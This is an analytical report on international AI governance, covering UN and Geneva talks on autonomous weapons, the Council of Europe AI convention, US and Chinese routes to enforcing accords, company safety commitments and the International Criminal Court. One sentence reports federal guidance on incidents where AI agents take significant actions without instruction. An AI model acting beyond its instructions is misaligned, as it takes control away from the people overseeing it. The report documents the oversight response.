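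The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the delegation also called any attempt to decide AI's future at the UN a gross violation of sovereignty that would stifle innovation. It therefore objected less to the meeting than to what might follow from it. The concern has some basis, because governments do cite old declarations when they argue for new rules. But a three-day exchange is far from centralized control, and diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without producing any binding rules.

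Klare connects the vote with President Trump's description of AI as a race in which America should achieve global dominance. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) makes the fullest case against slowing down while ahead, though it comes from outside the government. McBride and Thierer argue that rivals would use any American limit to catch up or overtake, and that states cheat when their security is at stake. They also doubt that anyone could detect the cheating, because inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which no country or company would want to grant. They say monitoring was feasible for nuclear weapons because the materials were scarce and hard to move.

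Their argument about monitoring matters most, because if it is right, the two-builder pact fails whenever its terms are demanding enough to be useful. Their claim that safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations" is much broader, and it is hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union's acceptance of limits on its missiles. As evidence, they mention that China declined the 2024 blueprint on military AI. But the United States declined its successor in 2026, so authoritarian governments are not the only ones reluctant to sign such texts.

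Chinese officials usually defend their position on grounds of fairness. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, a complaint the Foreign Ministry repeated about the San Francisco Declaration. China has an obvious grievance, because its companies cannot freely buy the best chips. But the principle also suits China, since it would require nothing of Chinese developers, while the United States could hardly honor it without loosening its export controls. It would also give Beijing a respectable reason to reject a freeze that left China permanently behind.

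Both governments object most to the burdens that would fall on themselves. Their public reasons may not be their real ones, so their behavior when negotiators start writing rules is a better test.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have come closest to writing such rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons likely to cause excessive injury or to strike civilians indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols, and campaigners want a new one for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties, which include the United States, China, Russia and Israel, decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree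 to more talks* (2026) explains.

That rule makes Geneva attractive to a military power that expects to be outvoted elsewhere. In a 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, the United States praised the convention's expert group for its delegates' military, technical and legal experience. The praise may well be sincere, but the United States also has a veto in the group.

In 2019 the parties agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Two years later, at their five-yearly review conference, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing those negotiations. The United States proposed a nonbinding code of conduct, which attracted little support. The parties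 settled on ten days of further talks in 2022 to consider "possible measures".

The next mandate, from November 2023, went a little further and required the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group had to do this by consensus and without prejudging the kind of instrument, which left open whether it would be legally binding.

#### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its resolutions do not bind members, but the votes show how many governments support a proposal and record which ones oppose it. A disarmament draft goes first to the First Committee, where every member state can vote, and then to the full Assembly.

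| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, Nov 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, Dec 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Assembly, Dec 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, Nov 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, Dec 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Assembly, Dec 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
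| Assembly, Dec 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| First Committee, Oct 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The first text mostly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents. China abstained, and the United States neither opposed the text nor abstained.

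In 2024 the Assembly added informal consultations in New York but did not call for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes this omission to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. American diplomats could therefore influence the wording even though the Assembly decides by majority, probably because the sponsors wanted a text that the main military powers could tolerate.

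The 2025 text was still modest. It asked the parties to the weapons convention to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation", wording that Stop Killer Robots complained about in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the sponsors finally asked for negotiations, and 163 states voted in favour. The United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China abstained again.

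The United States changed its position on autonomous weapons between 2023 and 2026, when the resolutions became more demanding and the presidency changed hands. Either could explain the change. American votes on military AI in general point to the new administration, because the United States switched from yes in 2024 to no in 2025 even though the two resolutions were similar.

The General Assembly resolution on nuclear command systems demanded that humans keep control and oversight of them, much as Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024. But the United States, Russia, France and Britain were among the nine states that voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Nuclear powers may accept a principle when they state it themselves but still not want the Assembly to impose it on them.

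#### The road to the November conference

By August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Far fewer, just over 70, had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, and 66 of those were parties to the convention. The convention also allows a majority of its parties, 65 or more, to have a negotiating conference called, so 66 was barely enough.

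The expert group met for the last time under its old mandate in the week ending 4 September. On the final day, Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, quoted diplomats who doubted that the group would agree on a text, because of American and Russian opposition. But the group adopted its report by consensus that day, according to a United Nations transcript.

The opposition had probably changed the draft by then. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in Geneva amending the document and removed a requirement that a human check targets preselected by AI before a strike. That requirement is close to the central provision for anyone who wants meaningful human control over weapons. Its removal is the clearest example in these talks of leading military states using their participation to reduce an agreement's depth.

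On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. They wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal to start negotiations.

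The United States proposed five years of work on a nonbinding instrument. In a working paper described in Actualno's *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* (2026), it argued that governments could adopt nonbinding rules faster and update them as the technology changed. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, since only the states that ratified it would have to follow it, and that autonomous functions might protect civilians by making attacks more precise. The concern about speed is hard to reconcile with a five-year timetable. The concern about separate regimes is more serious, though it would largely disappear if the United States joined the treaty.

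#### The conference and its result

The conference opened on 16 November and stalled the same day. Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to the terms on which observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, could take part. No other state supported the demand, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule let a single state block the agenda. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the dispute forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings.

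On the last scheduled day, Russian delegates repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, as the deadline approached. The talks ended at about 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

The parties gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, again by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

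The mandates have progressed somewhat, from possible measures in 2021 to elements in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. The United States also compromised on the timetable, since two years is much closer to what the treaty's supporters wanted than five, but it conceded nothing on legal force. The November decision does not require any government to change a weapon, a test or an order to its troops, and any single party can still block whatever the group writes.

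#### Who wanted what

Press accounts often group the United States and Russia as the main opponents, and both consider existing international law sufficient. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026) sets out the differences. A Russian official told the conference that existing law fully covers these weapons and needs no adaptation. Moscow also wants definitions agreed before rules, partly because it fears that a treaty would cover highly automated systems already in service. American officials put more weight on applying existing law through testing, legal reviews and operating procedures. Israel argues that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, and that its legality depends on how forces use it and what part humans play.

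The two big objectors also behaved differently. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia obstructed deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States may have been constructive partly because Russia was certain to block a binding mandate, so being constructive did not risk producing one. It is unknown whether the United States would have used its own veto.

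China's position is less clear. In 2021 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, so it could have kept building them. It abstained in New York in 2023 and 2026. Yet the Guardian's account of the November conference lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", which seems about right.

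Accounts of the European states' positions conflict. Bot Mutiny and International Business Times UK both name France and Germany among the 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3, which also draws on the Guardian, lists both with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a binding law. Kommersant's list of sceptics includes the other four countries but not France or Germany. The most likely explanation is that France and Germany wanted negotiations but not a fully binding result. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was promoting a mix of binding and nonbinding provisions, which would fit both descriptions. Britain's position is clearer because it did not back the Irish-led call. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the strongest supporters of a treaty.

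This lineup mostly fits the idea that states resist agreements that would make them give something up. The firmest objectors have advanced autonomous weapons programs, while many of the treaty's supporters have little to give up. Ukraine is an exception. Its forces depend heavily on increasingly autonomous drones, yet the Guardian lists it among the states open to a protocol. But Ukraine and China both knew that Russia would block a binding mandate. Under a consensus rule, a government can support a demanding text at little risk if it expects another state to block it, so their openness in November is weak evidence that either would accept the limits if Russia withdrew its objection.

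## How an accord becomes a rule for an AI company

Even if the Geneva talks had produced a binding protocol and the United States had signed it, American companies would have had no new rule to obey until the United States ratified it, it entered into force and a domestic law required them to comply. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which also covers democracy and the rule of law, is the one AI treaty that has advanced far enough to show where this process breaks down. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union.

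### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party must take measures to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. Each party must also have rules on transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Parties must also assess and reduce risks, require testing before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

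Most of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and "maintain" means that laws a party already has can be enough. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms this in an explanatory report issued with the treaty, and adds that the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights obligations. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is a good guide to what the negotiators meant. A state with reasonable laws on discrimination and data protection could probably ratify the treaty and change very little.

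The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, for instance under a government contract. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" but chooses how. It can apply the convention's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures may be voluntary and need not include new legislation. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

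Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists declarations from three signatories on how they will cover private actors. Norway and the EU will apply the convention's full duties to companies, the EU mainly through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. The page lists no declaration from the United States.

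*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found, from interviews with people involved in the negotiations, that the United States would not have signed without this choice. EU officials wanted the duties to cover companies unless a state exempted them. The American delegation insisted that the duties cover companies only if a state chose to include them. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so the delegation could accept binding rules only for the public sector. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the Americans. Early drafts had covered both public and private developers, but the July 2023 draft did not, and companies' attendance at the plenary sessions fell considerably after it came out. American companies had concluded that the treaty would not lead to new regulation of them.

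Three further exclusions apply whatever a party declares. The convention does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The United States wanted national security uses covered, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on them. But the European Commission had no mandate from EU member states to negotiate on national security, and the United States gave way. So leading states do not always push for the weaker text, although in this case the stronger text would also have kept out a rival.

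If the United States ratified the convention, it would normally exempt OpenAI's work on training a new model as research. It is unclear whether a model that a developer uses only internally counts as available for use. If OpenAI adapted the model for the armed forces, the defence exclusion would apply. If a federal agency used it to decide benefit claims, the agency would have to meet all the convention's duties. If OpenAI sold it to the public, the convention would affect the company only through whatever measures the US government had chosen. The convention could improve how a welfare office treats people, which is one of its purposes, but it sets no limit on training compute or on how capable a model may become.

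Each party would report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference could recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes, but it could not inspect a company or fine a government. Each party must also set up its own independent oversight body.

### One ratification out of five

The EU became the first to ratify the convention on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). By 23 October no one else had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl, so the convention was not in force.

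The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification doesn't count toward those three because the EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. Fifteen member states have signed, including very small ones such as Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. If those three and Uruguay ratified, the treaty would take effect three to four months after the last ratification, even if no country that builds the most capable models had ratified it.

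The United States signed the convention the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. China has not signed and currently cannot, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped negotiate the text may sign. Once the convention is in force, China could be invited to join, but every party would have to consent.

Signing may already have given governments most of what they wanted. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. A signatory can present itself as a supporter of rights-based AI regulation without passing a law. It must avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, but that is a light duty when the text leaves so much to each party. Portfolio suggests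 that ratification has been slow because domestic approval takes time and because governments may be wary of a conference that could gradually restrict their choices while competitors stay out.

The EU faced neither problem to the same degree because it had adopted its AI Act before it signed. Hoxtell reports that EU negotiators knew compliance with that law would satisfy the convention, and that this guided their whole approach. The one ratification so far is therefore almost purely a selection effect, and European companies would have had their rules without the treaty.

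### How the United States consents and changes its mind

A president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate has approved a Council of Europe treaty on technology before, the Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States signed in 2001 and ratified in 2006. But the United States makes most of its international agreements without a two-thirds vote, and an AI accord could take any of four routes.

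| Route | Who must approve | How a later president can reverse it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Gives notice under the treaty's terms, in practice without a new Senate vote | Convention on Cybercrime |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Gives notice, but any statute passed with it stays until Congress repeals it | Trade agreement with Mexico and Canada |
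| Executive agreement | The president, within existing legal powers | Gives notice | Paris climate agreement |
| Political commitment | The president or an official | Stops honoring it | Bletchley Declaration |

The Senate vote makes a treaty much harder to join but not much harder to leave. Congress has occasionally tried to restrict withdrawal, as it did for NATO in 2023, but nobody has tested in court whether it can. A statute lasts longer because a president cannot cancel it.

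An accord on AI would usually need a statute to bind companies in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the country internationally without being law that American courts will enforce. If the parties promise only to "adopt or maintain" measures, each government still has to write them. If the president relies on an executive order instead of a statute, the next president can cancel it in a day.

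The duties that the negotiators accepted in the convention matched Biden's executive order, as Hoxtell notes. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, less than five months after the United States signed the convention. Some of the substance survived, because the administration later issued guidance for federal agencies that kept testing and impact assessments for riskier uses. In June 2026 Trump also replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, as Tanner and colleagues note. He did not need Congress for any of these changes, and the American signature remained in place.

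### What American law could enforce now

If the United States and China agreed to test every highly capable model before release, the closest existing US measure would be Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how it works. Security agencies led by the National Security Agency were to develop classified tests of hacking ability to determine whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, but the developer can refuse.

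The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its opening section credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about competitiveness, and that the final text cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30.

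The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. Tanner and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether the model is covered. CAISI, the government's testing center, has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it was unclear whether the new arrangement would connect to them. The arrangement could still produce useful information, and a company that wants government contracts or good relations with the White House may feel pressure to take part.

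Later guidance has also been voluntary. In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The White House separately called on companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

Washington can do more than ask AI companies to comply. In June 2026 it cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government did this without an accord or a frontier AI law from Congress, so it can evidently act fast against one company when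 it thinks security is at stake. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on their largest training runs, and a president could try that again. But a standing limit on what every company may train at home would be much harder to defend in court than a duty to report.

Congress could supply the missing power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December 2026, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would allow, and so in which accords they could put into effect:

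- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the power to block a model would be its main use to an accord.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would suit an agreement on testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

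Only the last of these comes close to a power to enforce a cap on training, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, at least twice the estimated American lead over China. If the accord took effect at once and the law did not, the United States could be in breach for a year or more while trying to comply. Chayes and Chayes had this kind of failure in mind, and it suggests that Congress would have to legislate before an accord took effect.

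### How China consents and directs its companies

China's ratification process is shorter. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a group of about 170 legislators, decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the president acts on its decision. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements alone. The Communist Party's leaders settle the matter before any vote, so they don't risk having a minority block a treaty, as 34 senators can in the United States. China ratified the agreement for its World AI Cooperation Organization within four months of signing it, while the EU took 20 months to ratify the convention. This comparison somewhat overstates China's speed, since the organization was its own project, but nothing in the procedure would slow a more demanding treaty that the leadership wanted.

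The Chinese state also has more ways to regulate a developer. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can refuse or delay registration, which comes close to the licensing that the American order rules out. But the rules focus on the output that the public sees, and they exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A training run therefore falls outside the main Chinese rules on generative AI, much as it falls outside the Council of Europe convention.

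Chinese officials sometimes give companies instructions without a written rule. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. The companies wanted to keep buying it because they were short of computing power. If Beijing accepted a cap on training compute, it could probably tell Moonshot and Alibaba to observe it within weeks.

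That speed has a drawback for anyone signing an agreement with China, because an informal instruction leaves little public record and officials can relax it as quietly as they gave it. American companies would probably fight a cap in court, and the other side could follow the case publicly. The American government is more likely to have trouble getting companies to comply with a limit, while in China the main doubt is whether the leadership wants the limit at all.

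### The companies' own promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments tried to bypass this chain by getting promises directly from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more signed later. The twenty include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Three are Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), but Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

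Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep the risks below these thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Neither leading state has promised anything as strict in an AI accord. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

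By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. None of the three Chinese signatories had. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit, so these three would have had one anyway. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs around the February 2025 deadline. Some of them might have done so eventually without the summit, but the timing suggests that they at least published sooner because of it.

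The safety frameworks that companies published were often thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Low scores were to be expected, since industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The gap between 35% and 52% is harder to excuse, because other AI companies had already shown how to close it.

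Those scores measure documents, and a company can write a good framework and ignore it or write a poor one and behave well. The evidence on conduct is patchier:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honoring them.
- xAI had only a draft framework at the Paris deadline. It missed its own date in May for a final version, which came out in August.
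- Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people to make weapons of mass destruction. This was a real cost, but Anthropic was following a policy that it had adopted before Seoul.

Companies have weakened the promise to stop more than their other promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Time reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that one company stopping would not help while others carried on. Companies here face the same problem that Barrett describes among states, and the Seoul commitments gave them no way to hold each other to their promises.

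Some of the promise made in Seoul has since become law, though not through a treaty. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is hard to say how much Seoul influenced this law, because three leading developers already had frameworks. New York has also passed legislation on the most capable models, according to Pillsbury (2026), but a bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws.

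## The Rome Statute, which the strongest states stayed outside

The AI accords described so far apply only to governments and companies that agreed to them. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the Court can sometimes prosecute citizens of a state that never joined. How the strongest states have responded to this power is relevant to any attempt to apply AI rules to the United States and China without their consent.

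### What the Court does and who is outside it

The Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, which is the unlawful use of armed force by one state against another. It cannot try a state or a company. It has no police, so its parties must arrest suspects for it, even a serving head of state. The Rome Statute allows no reservations (International Criminal Court, 2021), so a government cannot join and exempt its own soldiers.

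The Statute has 125 parties, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined. President Clinton signed it on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. President Bush renounced the signature, citing fears of politically motivated prosecutions of Americans, according to *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. Russia and Israel also signed and later said they would not join, while China and India never signed.

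Over the past year, Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (Nauru) and Tajikistan decided to leave the Rome Statute, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). A withdrawal takes effect a year after the state gives notice, so all seven still count among the 125 parties. If all seven leave and no other state joins, 118 parties will remain.

Their reasons differ. In its formal notice, Chad complained that nine of the Court's 13 investigations concerned African countries (United Nations, *Chad*, 2026). It did not mention the United States there, although the Associated Press reports that Chad cited American pressure. Venezuela also alleged regional bias, but the Court is investigating its crackdowns on protesters (*ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw*). Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November 2026, the day Vladimir Putin came to visit. The Court had ruled in March that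 Tajikistan should have arrested him on an earlier trip (Trend, *Tajikistan notifies UN of ICC withdrawal, effective November 20, 2027*, 2026).

Hungary gave notice in 2025, under Viktor Orbán, that it would leave the Rome Statute. After a change of government, parliament voted 133 to 37 to stay, according to Newsday. Hungary cancelled the notice on 29 May 2026, days before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

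### How the Court reaches citizens of non-parties

Under Article 12, the Court has jurisdiction if the suspect is a citizen of a party or if the crime took place on a party's territory. The territorial rule lets the Court prosecute citizens of non-parties. A non-party can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over particular crimes, as Ukraine did before it became a party in 2025.

Kaul's *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction* traces the statute's article on jurisdiction through rival proposals from Germany, South Korea, the United States and others. Germany wanted the Court to be able to try the crimes covered by the statute wherever they happened. South Korea would have let it act if the victims' state, or the state holding the suspect, was a party. The United States wanted to require the consent of the suspect's own government. The compromise was much narrower than the German plan,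 but the United States still voted against the treaty, as did China and Israel.

The UN Security Council can also refer crimes to the Court from anywhere in the world. It has done so twice, for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a referral, and Russia and China vetoed one on Syria in 2014. The Darfur resolution also shielded citizens of non-parties other than Sudan who served in approved missions there, a condition set by the United States. The Council can also suspend any case for twelve months at a time, unless a permanent member vetoes the resolution.

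| Accusation | Can the Court act without the consent of the suspect's government? |
|---|---|
| An American soldier tortures a prisoner in Afghanistan | Yes, because Afghanistan is a party |
| A Russian official deports children from occupied Ukraine | Yes, because Ukraine accepted the Court's jurisdiction |
| A Chinese official persecutes a minority inside China | Only if the Security Council refers the case, and China has a veto |
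| An American president orders the invasion of a party | For aggression, only if the Security Council refers the case, and the United States has a veto |

The last row reflects an exception that the parties adopted in 2010. Unless the Council refers the case, the Court cannot prosecute a non-party's citizens for aggression, even if the attack took place on a party's territory. The exception covers the crime most closely tied to a government's central decisions about national security.

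Even when the Court has jurisdiction, a state's own proceedings come first under a principle called complementarity. The Court must reject a case that a state is already investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. The United States could therefore keep a soldier from being tried in The Hague by investigating the soldier properly at home. When the prosecutor opens an investigation on a party's referral or on the prosecutor's own initiative, the states concerned have one month to say that they are handling the matter. The prosecutor then normally defers to them and can review the deferral after six months. But the Court's judges decide whether the national proceedings are genuine, and the United States does not accept their authority to decide this.

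The United States objects more broadly that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. In August 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused Court officials of pursuing people "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction" (quoted in Massoud 2026, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*). The Court's supporters answer that the Statute puts no duty on the United States. If an American commits a murder in Paris, French courts can try the case without American consent, and France has passed some of that power to the Court. This argument seems right for ordinary soldiers. It is less clear for presidents and ministers, who normally have immunity from foreign courts, although the Court's judges have ruled that heads of state have no immunity at the Court.

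### American pressure on the Court

Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in 2002, within weeks of the Statute's entry into force. The Act bars most American cooperation with the Court and lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans the Court detains. Critics nicknamed it the Hague Invasion Act. The Act also cut military aid to many parties to the Statute, though not to NATO members and some other allies.

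A government could escape the aid cut by signing a bilateral immunity agreement, in which it promised not to surrender Americans to the Court without American consent. Article 98 of the Statute stops the Court from demanding a surrender that would break such an agreement. About 100 governments had signed by 2005, but many parties to the Statute refused, even at the risk of losing aid. *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Judith Kelley, 2007) attributes the refusals partly to the value that governments placed on the Court and on keeping their commitments. The aid cuts also hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American officers while China offered its own training, and Congress repealed the restrictions on military aid in 2008.

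The United States first sanctioned Court officials over Afghanistan. In March 2020 the Court's judges authorized an investigation that covered the Taliban, Afghan forces and Americans accused of torturing prisoners. The Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague that September, and President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, decided to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the accusations against Americans lower priority. He cited limited resources and the gravity of the other crimes. The sanctions had already ended, so they may not have been the reason, but his decision gave the United States much of what it wanted.

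American policy also depends on whom the Court is pursuing. In 2022 Congress allowed the government to help the Court investigate Russian crimes in Ukraine, although Russia, like the United States, is not a party to the Statute. But in response to the Court's warrants against Israeli leaders, President Trump authorized new sanctions in February 2025. By October 2026 the government had applied them to 17 people and organizations, including 13 current and former Court officials.

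The United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court on 9 October 2026. The measures freeze the Court's property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to give it money, goods or services, according to the government announcement in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026). A 180-day licence allows some dealings to continue while the parties address American concerns. It expires on 7 April 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). Human Rights Watch counts seven lawsuits in American courts against the sanctions.

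Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that foreign banks and suppliers may drop the Court because they fear the sanctions could cost them access to the American financial system. The Court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Japan, its largest contributor, paid its annual dues early. Earlier sanctions and visa restrictions had led the parties to move their annual assembly, which opened on 30 November, from New York to The Hague.

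The United States wants the Court to try only citizens of parties, according to Head Topics' *ICC States Prepare Response to 2027 US Sanctions on War Crimes Tribunal*. That would require an amendment to Article 12, which would take effect a year after at least two-thirds of the 125 parties (84) had adopted it and seven-eighths (110) had ratified it. Infokava puts the earliest possible vote in December 2027, eight months after the licence expires, so the parties could not change the treaty in time even if they all wanted to. Diplomats are discussing clarifying when the Court can intervene, which might be quicker, and some have suggested exempting sitting heads of state.

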